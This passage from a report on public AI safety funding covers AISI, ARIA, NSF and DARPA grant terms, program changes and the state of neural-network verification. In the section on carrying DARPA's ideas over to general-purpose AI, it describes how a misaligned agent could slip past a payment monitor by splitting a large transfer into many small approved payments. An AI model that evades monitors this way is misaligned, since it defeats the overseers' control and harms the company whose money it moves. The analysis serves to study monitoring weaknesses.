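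UKRI announced the target without giving its current average or saying when the count starts and stops. NSF's definition specifies both points, though researchers would be better served by a count that runs until they have a signed agreement. The Systemic Safety Grants took at most 155 days from deadline to public result. Halving that time would bring it to 78 days, which is still longer than the 66 days the government originally planned.

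## How grants are paid, supervised, redirected and ended

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays Alignment Project grants monthly in arrears, after the team has reported on its milestones, so teams start by spending their own money. The one exception is a single payment before the work begins, which AISI may make in "exceptional circumstances". It decides case by case and writes the decision into the funding agreement. AISI uses the same terms for its Challenge Fund, whose largest grant is £200,000.

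### Finding the cash first

Suppose a small non-profit wins £200,000 for a 12-month project and spends about £16,700 a month. It pays its staff through January and sends AISI its report at the start of February. If AISI takes until the end of February to check the report and pay, the non-profit will have spent £33,300 before it receives anything. The first payment covers only January's costs, so the shortfall returns to £33,300 by the end of March, and the same happens every month until the project ends.

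The non-profit therefore needs about a sixth of the grant in cash before it starts. If it has to buy £20,000 of equipment in January and spreads the other £180,000 evenly, it needs £50,000. If AISI sends a report back for corrections, the non-profit could have to cover another month's costs. A loan at 10% a year would cost about £2,500 in the simpler case, but a new charity may not find a lender. A large university could easily cover the gap, so the payment terms disadvantage the small newcomers that AISI says it wants.

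An advance helps only if AISI recovers it late. If AISI pays the non-profit £33,300 at the start and deducts that sum from the first two monthly claims, the non-profit can cover its costs in January and February but is £33,300 short again by the end of April. If AISI deducts the advance from the last two claims instead, the non-profit never runs short.

AISI has a good reason to pay in arrears. If it paid the whole £200,000 at the start and the charity closed after four months, AISI would have to try to recover about £133,000. AISI could compromise by paying each quarter in advance, which would put at most £50,000 at risk. That risk seems worth taking for organizations with small reserves, since AISI checks applicants' finances before making an award.

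Computing credits also narrow the gap, because the team doesn't have to pay for its experiments and wait for repayment. If £50,000 of the non-profit's package came as credits, the cash part would be £150,000 and the shortfall would be £25,000. AISI can offer credits for cloud computing and for sending requests to companies' models.

Some teams may be paid by a different organization. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit in the coalition, administers OpenAI's contribution, while AISI oversees the program. A team should check whose payment terms apply before it signs.

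### Milestones and advisers

AISI sets each team's reporting schedule while the team is writing its full application. How often the team reports depends on the project's milestones and how much help the project will need from its research sponsor. AISI provides report templates and may add review meetings. Challenge Fund recipients must report on their spending as well as their research.

Monthly payments suit some research better than others. A team collecting data can easily show what it collected each month, but a mathematician trying to prove that a method of supervising AI works may have only failed attempts to show. If her milestone is to prove the theorem, AISI could withhold a payment even though she did the work, which would encourage her to promise an easier theorem next time. A milestone such as "write up each approach and explain why it failed" avoids this problem because she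 can meet it through her own effort, and AISI still learns why the approaches failed.

When a project ends, the team sends AISI a final report on its findings, deliverables and outcomes, and AISI assesses whether the team achieved everything it had agreed to. This assessment could discourage sensible changes of plan. A team that discovers in its third month that the original experiment can't work should drop it, but would then fail if AISI judged it strictly against the original agreement. AISI could record changes to the agreement as it approves them and judge the final report against the latest version.

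AISI also offers projects an experienced alignment researcher "to bounce ideas off throughout the project". This is particularly useful to economists or complexity theorists who are new to the field and may not know which of their assumptions about AI systems are unrealistic. It also takes a lot of staff time, since two hours a week for each of 60 projects would require the equivalent of more than three full-time researchers.

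The sponsor may also take part in the project's monitoring reviews, which could make a team less candid. An economist who realizes that her model doesn't describe real AI systems should tell her sponsor at once, but she may hesitate if the sponsor also helps judge her progress. AISI could reduce this problem by having someone else approve the payments.

### Annual reports and phased contracts

NSF supervises its grants much more lightly. They usually run for several years, and researchers normally report once a year and at the end. A group could spend most of a year on a failing approach before its program officer heard about it. But the arrangement also lets the group take on a doctoral student and pursue a question that may produce nothing for two years.

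DARPA supervises closely, with monthly calls and visits in its AIQ program, and it can decline to fund a team after any phase. That decision might depend on targets like those in its GARD program. A defense for image classifiers that recovered 60% of the accuracy lost to an attack would have passed GARD's first phase but missed the 70% target for the second. The program manager could still have kept the team if she thought its method would improve.

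Phases limit how much an agency spends on ideas that fail. Funding ten teams for three years at $1 million a year each costs $30 million. If the agency drops five of them halfway, it spends $22.5 million and can give the other $7.5 million to the teams that are doing well. But phases also give every team a reason to avoid risks as the evaluation approaches. A team with an untested idea that might double its score or ruin it will probably wait until after the evaluation to try it, and if DARPA drops the team, it will never get the chance.

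### ARIA's change of course

ARIA changed its Safeguarded AI program partway through, for reasons that had little to do with the teams' performance. The £59 million program began in 2024 with three parts. In the first, researchers would build mathematical tools for describing a system and checking proofs about it. In the second, a single non-profit would receive £18 million to develop AI that could use the tools. In the third, teams would apply the results in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials.

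ARIA held a two-stage competition for the £18 million. According to the archived calls in its *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months developing full proposals. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) required a British base and the ability to recruit world-class machine-learning researchers.

In late 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA stopped the competition. David Dalrymple, then the programme director, explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Four or five successive models from the leading companies had exceeded his expectations, as had their results in tests by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. He now expected that many of the skills the non-profit was supposed to develop would soon appear without ARIA's help, and he thought ARIA would probably select no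 winner. When he mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, the officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed during a call.

ARIA then reviewed the applied work. It dropped a planned second call for uses in physical systems and moved its main demonstrations to cybersecurity, according to its program overview, *Safeguarded AI*. The applied teams it had already funded could finish their projects, and ARIA considered extensions for a few that had made exceptional progress. The contracts of the teams building the tools did not change. Nora Ammann, the program's technical specialist, replaced Dalrymple as director, and he stayed on as an adviser.

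In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann confirmed that ARIA had moved the £18 million, about 30% of the program's budget, to the tools. She cited the speed of AI progress and a problem with the program's original aim, which was to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies its safety. She thought timely international agreement on this had become less likely, so ARIA would concentrate on making society more resilient. ARIA added in its program overview that events had disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

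The argument from AI progress is persuasive about skills. ARIA's £18 million could not have matched the companies' spending on training. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, rebuilt a 16,000-line software toolkit on its own, which would take human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. Writing software is different from proving it correct, but a model that can complete a job of that size is a much better starting point for writing proofs than ARIA could have assumed in 2024.

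However, besides skills, ARIA had asked the non-profit for strong governance and security, and for an alternative route to safe and powerful AI. Better commercial models don't provide either. ARIA's tools should let people use an AI system that they don't fully trust, because separate software checks its proofs. But people still have to decide what the AI should prove, and Ammann acknowledges that how much AI can help with this depends on how reliable and well aligned it is.

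The competing teams lost their chance at £18 million shortly before the deadline, although ARIA had paid for their earlier preparation. Continuing would have been worse for them, since they would have finished proposals that the director already expected to reject. ARIA could have treated them better by telling them at the start what kind of AI progress would make the competition pointless, so that they could judge the risk of cancellation.

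The theory teams were less exposed. In September 2026, ARIA listed 11 of 18 projects on the mathematical foundations as active and seven as closed. The closed projects probably reached their planned end, since ARIA had not changed the tool builders' contracts.

ARIA has kept more freedom to change its plans in its newest call, which opened on 4 September 2026. Teams will build secure software in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each system to find weaknesses. ARIA reviews applications every quarter and may fund none of them, pause the call or close it early. The program is due to end at the end of 2027, so a team that learns of its award on 30 November 2026 could complete at most seven cycles.

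### The missing second round

On 20 February 2026 the UK government announced that a second round of the Alignment Project was "due to open this summer", and in March the AI Security Institute (AISI) was still telling applicants to expect it. By August, AISI had changed the notice on the fund's website to say that a similar program was unlikely in 2026. It gave no reason for the change and no date for the other academic grants it expected to offer.

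Several people behind the first round left AISI in 2026. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving "for family reasons", to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area, and would continue to advise the institute. He then founded Resolution, the non-profit that received the $160 million grant, with colleagues from AISI and the research group Timaeus. Resolution names as founders two other members of the AISI alignment team that had run the Alignment Project, and it expected more to join.

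There is no evidence that these departures caused AISI to drop the second round. The institute may have lacked the money, wanted to see results from the first 60 projects before funding more, or preferred a different kind of grant. Establishing a link would require knowing when AISI made the decision and who was available to run another round at the time.

The departures could also affect grants AISI has already made, because its alignment team provides the advisers. AISI was still offering that support in August. A team whose adviser has left should ask for a replacement early, particularly if the team is new to the field.

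The change of plan was hardest on people who had organized their work around the second round. A professor whose project narrowly missed out in February might have kept a researcher on for six months, hoping to win a summer award with a revised proposal. If AISI was unsure it would have the budget or staff for another round, it should have called the plan provisional.

AISI could still help some of these applicants without a new call, because its reviewers have already assessed the 41 shortlisted proposals that it didn't fund. At the first round's average of £450,000, the best ten would cost £4.5 million. The teams would have to update their plans, especially for experiments on particular models, but AISI would not have to screen another 800 forms.

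### After NSF's program

NSF archived its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program after the two deadlines in the program's only call and gave no reason. The call had set no further deadlines, so the program may have run its planned course.

Archiving a program closes it to new applicants but doesn't end existing NSF awards. NSF separately terminated grants in many fields in 2025. Finding out whether it cut short any of the safety awards would require comparing each award's current end date and amount in NSF's public records with the original terms.

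The closest program to a successor is AI Forge, which DARPA and NSF announced in June 2026. Griffin (2026), writing for a company that sells grant-writing software, reported in *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge* that, at launch, universities could expect awards of about $750,000 to $3 million for projects of up to one year. NSF's earlier awards averaged $991,000 and typically had to last several years, so an AI Forge team would have much more to spend each month but far less time.

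AI Forge replaces only part of what NSF funded, because it is limited to interpretability, control and robustness against attack, all for national security. A group studying how a delivery robot can avoid pedestrians might struggle to fit its work to the new program. Non-profit research organizations, which could apply to NSF's program, can't apply to AI Forge.

Before the forum opened, DARPA and NSF asked universities to describe their AI expertise, computing facilities, national security partnerships and experience of putting research into use. Each university could send only one response. A young theory group would have had little to offer on the last two, and Griffin thought even strong AI departments might answer the last one poorly. Participants should also expect to share what they develop, preferably under open-source licenses. Sharing makes the research easier for others to check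 and use, but could deter a university that hopes to sell it.

The organizers published a list of 15 research challenges and plan to revisit it every six months, which should keep the program close to current problems. But a team that starts a 12-month project just after one revision will go through two more before it finishes, and its subject may no longer be on the list. The team would then have to change subjects to win a second award, even if the first project had gone well.

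AI Forge's eventual size is unclear. Griffin suggested 20 to 60 active projects, but the agencies had not disclosed a budget when he wrote. At $750,000 to $3 million each, that many projects would cost $15 million to $180 million a year. GovSignals counted no active projects in late August 2026.

### Students and new groups

A funder that commits money for only a few months at a time can respond quickly when AI changes. ARIA could redirect its £18 million because it had not yet signed an agreement for the money. But researchers often need longer commitments. An American doctorate takes about five years, so a 12-month award covers about a fifth of it. A professor with no other funding must either turn students away or take them on and hope to find the rest of the money.

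New groups lose a larger share of a short grant to administration. Suppose a group spends its first three months hiring and its last three applying for more money. A 12-month grant leaves six months for research, or half the grant period, while a three-year grant leaves 30 months, or 83%. An established department can start immediately with its existing staff, and can move a student to another professor's grant if the money stops. Short grants, like payment in arrears, therefore favor established departments.

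Private money may not fill this gap. Resolution doesn't plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring. It also acknowledges that recruiting experienced researchers from elsewhere could reduce opportunities for people early in their careers. This is a reason for public funders to pay for training, even when philanthropists can offer more money for research.

A funder can keep much of its flexibility by committing to people for longer than to topics. AISI could guarantee a student four years of support and review her project every year. If a new model made her experiment pointless, she would start another without losing her income. The guarantee would leave less money for new ideas. Setting aside £100,000 for a student's later years in each of the 60 alignment projects would have taken £6 million, or 22% of the £27 million fund.

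Cutting a program does less harm when researchers can finish the work they have started. ARIA allowed this when it canceled the next phase of its applied work but kept funding the existing teams. When DARPA drops a university team between phases, it could similarly support the team's students for a few months. The agency would save slightly less money, but professors would have less reason to keep students out of its programs.

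The right cycle length also depends on the work. Eight-week cycles make sense for secure software, because an attack can show within days whether a component is secure. They would be a poor fit for a proof about supervising AI, because a funder can learn almost nothing from two months without a result.

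## What DARPA's assurance programs have produced

DARPA has finished two programs, Assured Autonomy and GARD, so it has the longest record of any public funder in this field. The programs produced demonstrations on real vehicles, free software, and a community of researchers who can prove facts about small neural networks. It is less clear how much of this helps with general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots.

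### Verify, monitor and fall back

In Assured Autonomy's idea of continual assurance, the safety case made during design rests on stated assumptions, such as a clean camera lens. Monitors check these assumptions during operation, and if one fails, a simpler and better understood system takes over. DARPA chose military vehicles as test cases but expected commercial developers to use the tools too.

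The fallback is necessary because engineers can't certify a neural network the way they certify other aircraft software. They normally trace the code back to written requirements and measure how much of it their tests exercise. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) explains that nothing in a learned component's code can be traced to what its designers intended. The company, which led one of the program's teams, also thought mathematical proof was not yet ready for such components, so it accepted that the network might behave unexpectedly and surrounded it with monitors that could switch to a safe alternative.

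The best evidence for this design comes from a system without machine learning. Since 2014, F-16 fighters have carried software that monitors the aircraft's path and takes over if the plane is about to hit the ground. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) credits the software with saving 13 pilots and calls run-time monitoring the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers. The software entered service three years before DARPA announced Assured Autonomy, so those rescues aren't a result of the program. But they show that a simple monitor can make an unpredictable controller safer, at least when the danger is easy to define.

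A monitor can also be wrong, and a proof may depend on several assumptions at once. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021), which DARPA partly funded, addresses this problem using a simulated undersea vehicle. Suppose a proof of safe steering assumes that the current is weak, the sonar is working and the position estimate is accurate, and that each assumption has a 95% chance of holding. All three hold 86% of the time if they fail independently, 95% if they always fail together, and 85% if no two ever fail at once. An engineer who looked only at the individual monitors would overestimate how often the proof applies.

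### An aircraft that steers by camera

The program's best-documented demonstration was an aircraft that taxied by camera. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes TaxiNet, a 24-layer network for this task. The network uses a picture of the taxiway to estimate the aircraft's distance from the center line in meters and its heading error in degrees. A controller uses these two numbers to steer. If the network mistakes a shadow for the center line, a correctly working controller will still steer the aircraft to the wrong place.

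Boeing supplied a simulator and a small test aircraft, and teams from the University of California, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT added their safety tools. Berkeley's VerifAI helped engineers analyze the system during design. During operation, monitors checked for unusual inputs. According to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), the monitors detected an obstacle during a live run, and the aircraft steered around it. When the camera's view was noisy or blocked, the aircraft stopped until it could continue safely.

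Collins also tested what happens when the network itself is faulty. Cofer's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* describes the company's safety architecture, which used several different kinds of monitor so that no single blind spot would affect them all. Videos on the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal show the monitors intervening after a simulated defect. This is useful evidence that the switch works, but the engineers chose the defect and knew what to look for, so a defect nobody had thought of would be a harder test.

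DARPA's announcement doesn't give the number of runs the teams made, obstacles they missed or times the aircraft stopped for no reason. These numbers matter because a few successes prove little. A system that fails in one run out of ten would still complete 30 runs without a failure about 4% of the time. Operators may also switch off a monitor that keeps stopping the aircraft for no reason.

DARPA's accounts of the other two vehicles have the same gap. HRL Laboratories verified software that separates the ground from obstacles in laser scans and tried it on a military off-road vehicle. DARPA reported "significant performance improvements over a baseline system" but gave no figure. For the undersea vehicle, built with Northrop Grumman, DARPA reported large savings in time and energy, which show that the vehicle was more useful but not that it was safer.

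The methods behind the demonstrations received more outside scrutiny. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020), published in the proceedings of a computer safety conference, describes a way to calculate, during operation, how confident a crew should be that a safety property holds. The researchers worked with industrial partners to apply it to an aviation system that uses a deep network. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023), also supported by the program, extended this work to properties besides safety, again using a taxiing aircraft as the example. Such a measure could warn a safety observer before the aircraft leaves the taxiway, but a published method is still far from a certified product.

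The program's software outlasted the demonstrations. Vanderbilt University built ALC, a set of tools for designing a vehicle with learned components, collecting its data, and training and checking it. The program's *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* also list design studios (shared online workspaces for such tools) and a competition in verifying neural networks. The competition provides the best measurements of what the technology can do.

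### What researchers can prove about a network

The competition, VNN-COMP, has run every year since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a range of inputs and a property that the network's outputs should have for every input in that range. A tool must prove the property or find a counterexample before time runs out. For an image classifier, the property might be that a photograph keeps the same label as long as no pixel's brightness changes by more than a fixed amount.

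Most of the leading tools calculate the range of values that each part of the network can produce. Suppose a neuron computes 2x − y, where x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.3. The result must lie between 0.5 and 1.1, so one calculation covers infinitely many inputs. The tool repeats this layer by layer. If the correct label's lowest possible score is still above every other label's highest, the tool has proved the property.

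These ranges become too wide as the calculation goes on. If a later neuron subtracts x from itself, the answer is always zero, but a tool using only the ranges will give a result between −0.2 and 0.2. Better tools track some of these relationships. They also split a problem into cases and check each one separately, but the number of cases can double with every uncertain neuron, so thirty such neurons could produce more than a billion cases.

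The competition had eight teams and 25 sets of problems in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). In 2026 it had 11 teams, 13 tools and 30 sets. The winning tool, alpha-beta-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94% (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). The table shows alpha-beta-CROWN's results on six sets. Parameters are the numbers that a network learns in training.

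| Network | Parameters | Property proved | Counterexample found | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Medium image classifier | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Large image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

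The collision-avoidance networks show how much the tools have improved. When researchers first tried to verify them, some runs took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds each, though faster hardware accounts for part of the gain.

The taxiing controller performs a task close to the one in Boeing's demonstration, and the results of verifying it are exact. To make the problem manageable, researchers replaced the camera with a second network that generates runway images from four numbers: the aircraft's position, its heading and two values that represent changes in the surroundings. They then used software tools to check whether the controller's output stayed close to the result of a simple formula. The proofs cover every combination of the four numbers within the chosen ranges. But they apply to a real aircraft only if the generated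 images resemble those from its camera, which a proof about the network can't establish.

The competition also doesn't cover behavior over time. When a controller steers, it changes the next picture it receives, so small errors can accumulate. Sasaki (2026) describes a separate competition for such closed-loop systems, in which tools analyze the network together with the machine it controls.

Eight of the 13 verification tools, including the winner, gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The organizers deduct 150 points for an incorrect answer and award 10 for a correct one. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT claimed to have proved all 200 properties, compared with 123 for the winner. That claim should be treated with caution because ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere, and the designers of this test warn that it may not expose false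 proofs. The organizers eventually want every tool to produce a proof that other software can check.

Several organizers also entered their own tools, which is a conflict of interest. They reduced the risk by running all entries on rented machines of similar cost and publishing the results and scoring scripts.

DARPA deserves only part of the credit for the competition. The 2026 report acknowledges support from ANSR, DARPA's program on combining machine learning with symbolic reasoning, and from NSF, the US Air Force and the German Research Foundation. Two companies paid for the computing. Some of the progress would probably have happened without DARPA, but the competition's results don't show how much.

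### The distance to a frontier language model

The largest network in the 2026 competition, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters. AI companies rarely publish the size of their best models, but a model with a trillion parameters, a round figure for comparison, would be about 7,200 times as large.

Even this comparison understates the gap. Language models are transformers, a type of network with more complicated internal operations, and the two networks in the competition's dedicated transformer test have at most 76,000 parameters. The trillion-parameter model would be 13 million times as large. The test's designers also simplified both networks to make them easier to verify, and the networks label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Some of the competition's other tests also include transformers. One of these tests has networks of up to 68 million parameters, but its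 problems vary only five input numbers.

Making a network easier to verify can also reduce its accuracy. The competition included image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. One of them labeled 83.5% of ordinary images correctly, but the winning tool could prove that the label would stay correct under tiny changes for only 66%. For changes up to four times as large, a network of the same design labeled 57.2% of ordinary images correctly, and the proofs covered 35.5%. A company would probably not accept such a loss in a commercial chatbot.

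Even with larger tools, researchers would still have to work out what to prove. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog if every pixel becomes slightly brighter, so researchers can define a range of images that should get the same answer. This is harder with language, because adding a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Nobody has a formula for which requests a chatbot should refuse, or for what counts as an honest answer.

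The sentence classifiers show one way around this. They detect, for example, whether a user is asking if she is talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence and several paraphrases into lists of 30 numbers, and a tool then checks every point in a box drawn around them. The winning tool found counterexamples in 61% of cases, although some of them may not correspond to anything a person could write. The proofs also cover only the tiny classifier, not the language model that produced the numbers.

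### GARD's tools after the handover

GARD produced free tools for testing defenses against manipulated inputs, including the Armory platform and a set of images for studying physical attacks. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, DARPA gave some of the program's tools to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which works to expand the US military's use of AI. Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, announced the transfer in March 2024 and said the office could adapt the tools to military needs.

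This is stronger evidence of transition than a public release, because a named office received the tools, but it doesn't show that the office used them or that any military system became harder to deceive. Turek also said that GARD had built state-of-the-art defenses, some with researchers at Google, but he gave no scores. Even a state-of-the-art defense could fall far short of the program's final target of recovering more than 95% of the accuracy lost to an attack.

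GARD's testing software needs regular updates because the AI libraries it works with keep changing. DARPA requested no money for the program in fiscal 2025, so any later upkeep had to come from the developers, volunteers or another sponsor. The images will stay useful longer because researchers can test new object detectors on the same photographs, although newer attacks may make them less representative.

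The handover does not show whether people still use GARD's tools, but an evaluator could find out with little effort. The public code repositories show when the developers last released an update and whether anyone answers bug reports. Recent papers by groups that GARD never funded would show whether Armory is useful to outsiders. For military use, the evaluator would have to ask CDAO which systems it has tested, what it found and whether anyone fixed the problem; even one documented fix would be stronger evidence of GARD's value than thousands of downloads.

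### The newer programs

ANSR aims to produce trustworthy autonomous systems, and its program manager told CSIAC that trust, informally, is confidence that a system can perform an "underspecified task". This is more ambitious than verifying a network, because a proof needs an exact specification. ANSR's support for the 2026 competition helped measure verification tools, but those results don't show whether the combined systems are safer. To find out, researchers would have to compare a combined system with a purely neural one on the same task, preferably under conditions new to both.

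AIQ is the program closest to general-purpose AI, because its theory teams try to make mathematically guaranteed predictions about transformer models. Kitware is building a toolkit called MAGNET to compare these predictions with the results of full-size models on large datasets. It also generates unusually difficult problems, because a theory that works only on familiar ones would not be very useful.

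By December 2025 Kitware had a workshop paper accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The paper proposes "evaluation cards" that record what a developer claims about a system and under what conditions, which could stop the developer from changing the claim after seeing the results. But workshop papers usually receive lighter review than main-conference papers, and this one is about how to run a fair test, not whether the theories passed it.

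A prediction also has to be better than an easy guess. Suppose a theory predicts that a new model will answer 80% of a set of problems correctly, and the model answers 78%. If the previous model scored 77% on similar problems, simply reusing that score would have given a closer prediction. Kitware could make its results much more informative by comparing each theory with a simple forecast from earlier scores. It could also report how wide the guaranteed range is, since a guarantee of between 40% and 100% would nearly always be right but rarely useful.

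SABER's team looks for flaws in battlefield systems, and the military has good reason to keep what the team finds secret. Outsiders may therefore never be able to judge the program by its most important findings. DARPA could still publish how many systems the team examined and what share of the flaws the systems' owners fixed.

CLARA began in February 2026, so a lack of results at the end of the year would not show that it had failed. Its first real test will be whether any team meets the first phase's error limit.

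### Whether the work helps with general-purpose AI

The most useful idea to carry over is the monitor with a fallback, because it works without proof about the model. Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its invoices. A simple program could allow payments of up to £1,000 to approved suppliers and send everything else to a person. The company could verify that program thoroughly without knowing how the agent makes decisions. This is close to the first of the Alignment Project's two questions, which is how to prevent dangerous actions an AI system may attempt.

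In the same example, the monitor wouldn't stop an agent that wanted to move money improperly, because the agent could make 50 payments of £900 and the monitor would approve them all. The company could add a daily limit, but only if it thought of this tactic in advance. A taxiing network can make mistakes, but it doesn't look for gaps in its monitor, whereas a misaligned agent might.

Some tasks are also much harder to monitor than payments. If an agent writes security software, the monitor must recognize subtle flaws in the code, which may be as difficult as writing the code correctly. The fallback can also be unsafe. An aircraft on a taxiway can usually stop safely, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records could leave doctors with incomplete records.

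Verification can still find serious problems in the small networks that control machines. Cofer (2023) reported an analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The aircraft always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. Ordinary testing could easily have missed this problem. DARPA may not have funded the analysis, but its programs were meant to make such results possible.

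A second argument for transfer is that the programs trained people. Vanderbilt, which built tools for Assured Autonomy, entered two tools in the 2026 competition. The references in Ladner and colleagues show that developers of another entry, NeuralSAT, have begun working on methods for large GPT-style models. Researchers who are used to stating a property and its assumptions before they claim success could improve AI safety research even if none of their current tools scale. DARPA could test this argument by finding out where the students it funded work now and what they study.

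So far, general-purpose AI may have helped verification more than verification has helped general-purpose AI. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Anthropic's Claude to write a verification tool, Vibecheck, in two months. It came second in the 2026 competition, solving 3,108 problems in the main track to the winner's 3,164, and gave no incorrect answers. AI that can write such tools reduces the work verification takes and lets small groups try more ideas. It does not by itself make it possible to prove properties of a trillion-parameter model, and Vibecheck solved fewer of the vision transformer problems than the winner did.

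The military setting also limits the benefits. A vehicle inspecting the seafloor has a defined mission, known sensors and an operator who can say what counts as failure, whereas a chatbot's developer doesn't know what millions of users will ask. Some of DARPA's successes will also make weapons and military vehicles more dependable, which helps the armed forces but may do little to reduce the risks from general-purpose AI.

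On the present evidence, a funder concerned with language models should borrow DARPA's methods of testing and monitoring but should not expect its proofs to scale up soon. AIQ could change that judgment. The most persuasive result would be accurate predictions about models released after the theories were published, with the failed predictions also reported.

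## What the NSF program has produced

Through its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) program, NSF funded many of the same methods as DARPA but let researchers choose which system to make safe. About half chose robots, vehicles or other machines. Only three of the 20 or 21 known projects concern language models or other generative AI. The awards with known end dates run until 2027, so it is too early to judge the program by its final results.

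### The awards

NSF planned to spend $20 million over two rounds, with about nine awards in each. Its "Foundation" projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and its larger "Synergy" projects up to $1.5 million over four. The first round slightly exceeded the plan, with 11 awards worth $10.9 million.

NSF named the first-round projects when it announced them. The agenda of a February 2025 meeting of the program's researchers at the University of Pennsylvania is a good guide to the second round. The agenda, ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, lists 21 short talks by SLES researchers. Eleven match ten of the first-round projects, one of which had two speakers. The other ten talks presumably come from the second round, although Claire Tomlin of Berkeley may have spoken for one of the two first-round projects in which her university was a partner. That suggests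 21 projects in total, counting Princeton's first-round project, whose team gave no talk. The total could be a little higher if a second-round team also gave no talk.

In the table, a dash marks an unconfirmed figure. The second-round institutions are those of the speakers and their known partners.

| Round | Institutions | Subject | Type | Known amount and end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wisconsin–Madison | Detecting unfamiliar data | General method | — |
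| 1 | Princeton | Supervising robots and cars | Machine | — |
| 1 | Virginia Tech, Berkeley | Power systems in rare events | Machine | — |
| 1 | Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | Safe reinforcement learning | General method | $750,000 at Arizona State; September 2027 |
| 1 | Pennsylvania | Robots that learn from camera images | Machine | — |
| 1 | Harvard | Fail-safes for generative AI | Generative AI | — |
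| 1 | Illinois, South Carolina | Autonomous systems facing unknown obstacles | Machine | — |
| 1 | Pennsylvania, Berkeley | Linking a robot's design to its experience in use | Machine | — |
| 1 | Virginia | Stress tests for driving software | Machine | — |
| 1 | Nebraska–Lincoln, Augusta | Assessing the safety of autonomous vehicles | Machine | — |
| 1 | UCLA, Illinois | Models that generate sequences | Generative AI | — |
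| 2 | Cornell, Georgia Tech | Combining two ways of learning control | Machine | September 2027 |
| 2 | Purdue, George Mason | Testing and repairing driving software | Machine | September 2027 |
| 2 | New Hampshire | Robots that help older people at home | Machine | $1,499,417 |
| 2 | Illinois | Monitoring and certifying foundation models | Generative AI | $800,000 |
| 2 | Illinois | Graph neural networks | General method | $800,000 |
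| 2 | Utah | Learning goals from human feedback | General method | — |
| 2 | Southern California | Systems with several agents | General method | — |
| 2 | Oregon State | Matching an agent's behavior to human norms | General method | — |
| 2 | Ohio State | Long-term safety when people and AI interact | General method | — |
| 2 (or 1) | Berkeley | Learning safety certificates | General method | — |

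The "type" column sorts projects by the system they aim to make safe, based on their titles, NSF's summaries and the teams' descriptions. A project counts as "machine" if it aims to protect a robot, vehicle, power grid or other physical system, whatever method it uses. It counts as "generative AI" if it concerns language models, foundation models or other models that generate content. All other projects count as "general method."

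By this rule, the first round has seven machine projects, two on generative AI and two on general methods. The second round has three machine projects, one on generative AI and six on general methods, if Tomlin's project is counted in that round. The second-round counts are less certain because several projects were classified by the title of a talk. For example, if the agents in the Southern California project are robots, it should be counted as a machine project.

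Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, appears in three first-round titles. Vision or perception appears in two, and one of Pennsylvania's projects combines both. Sorting the projects by method instead of by system would therefore put some of them in two groups.

The few known award amounts are at or near NSF's limits. *Illinois team receives NSF grant for safe graph neural networks* (Adams, 2024) reports an award of $800,000, the most a Foundation project could receive. Illinois received the same amount for its work on foundation models. The University of New Hampshire's award for *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place* is $583 below the limit for a Synergy project.

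Arizona State University's *Safe Distributional-Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Systems* lists $750,000 over four years. Only Synergy projects could last that long, and they had to cost more than $800,000, so the $750,000 is probably Arizona State's share of a project with three universities.

### From plans to results

The University of Nebraska–Lincoln and Augusta University have presented a result that closely matches their plan. They set out to judge the safety of a whole vehicle, including how its learned components interact with one another and with the road. According to the abstract on Augusta University's website, their methods should give a yes-or-no verdict and a numerical measure of safety. The numerical measure matters because small risks add up. For example, if a car has a 99.9% chance of passing each pedestrian safely, and the encounters are independent, it has a 37% chance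 of passing 1,000 pedestrians without an incident.

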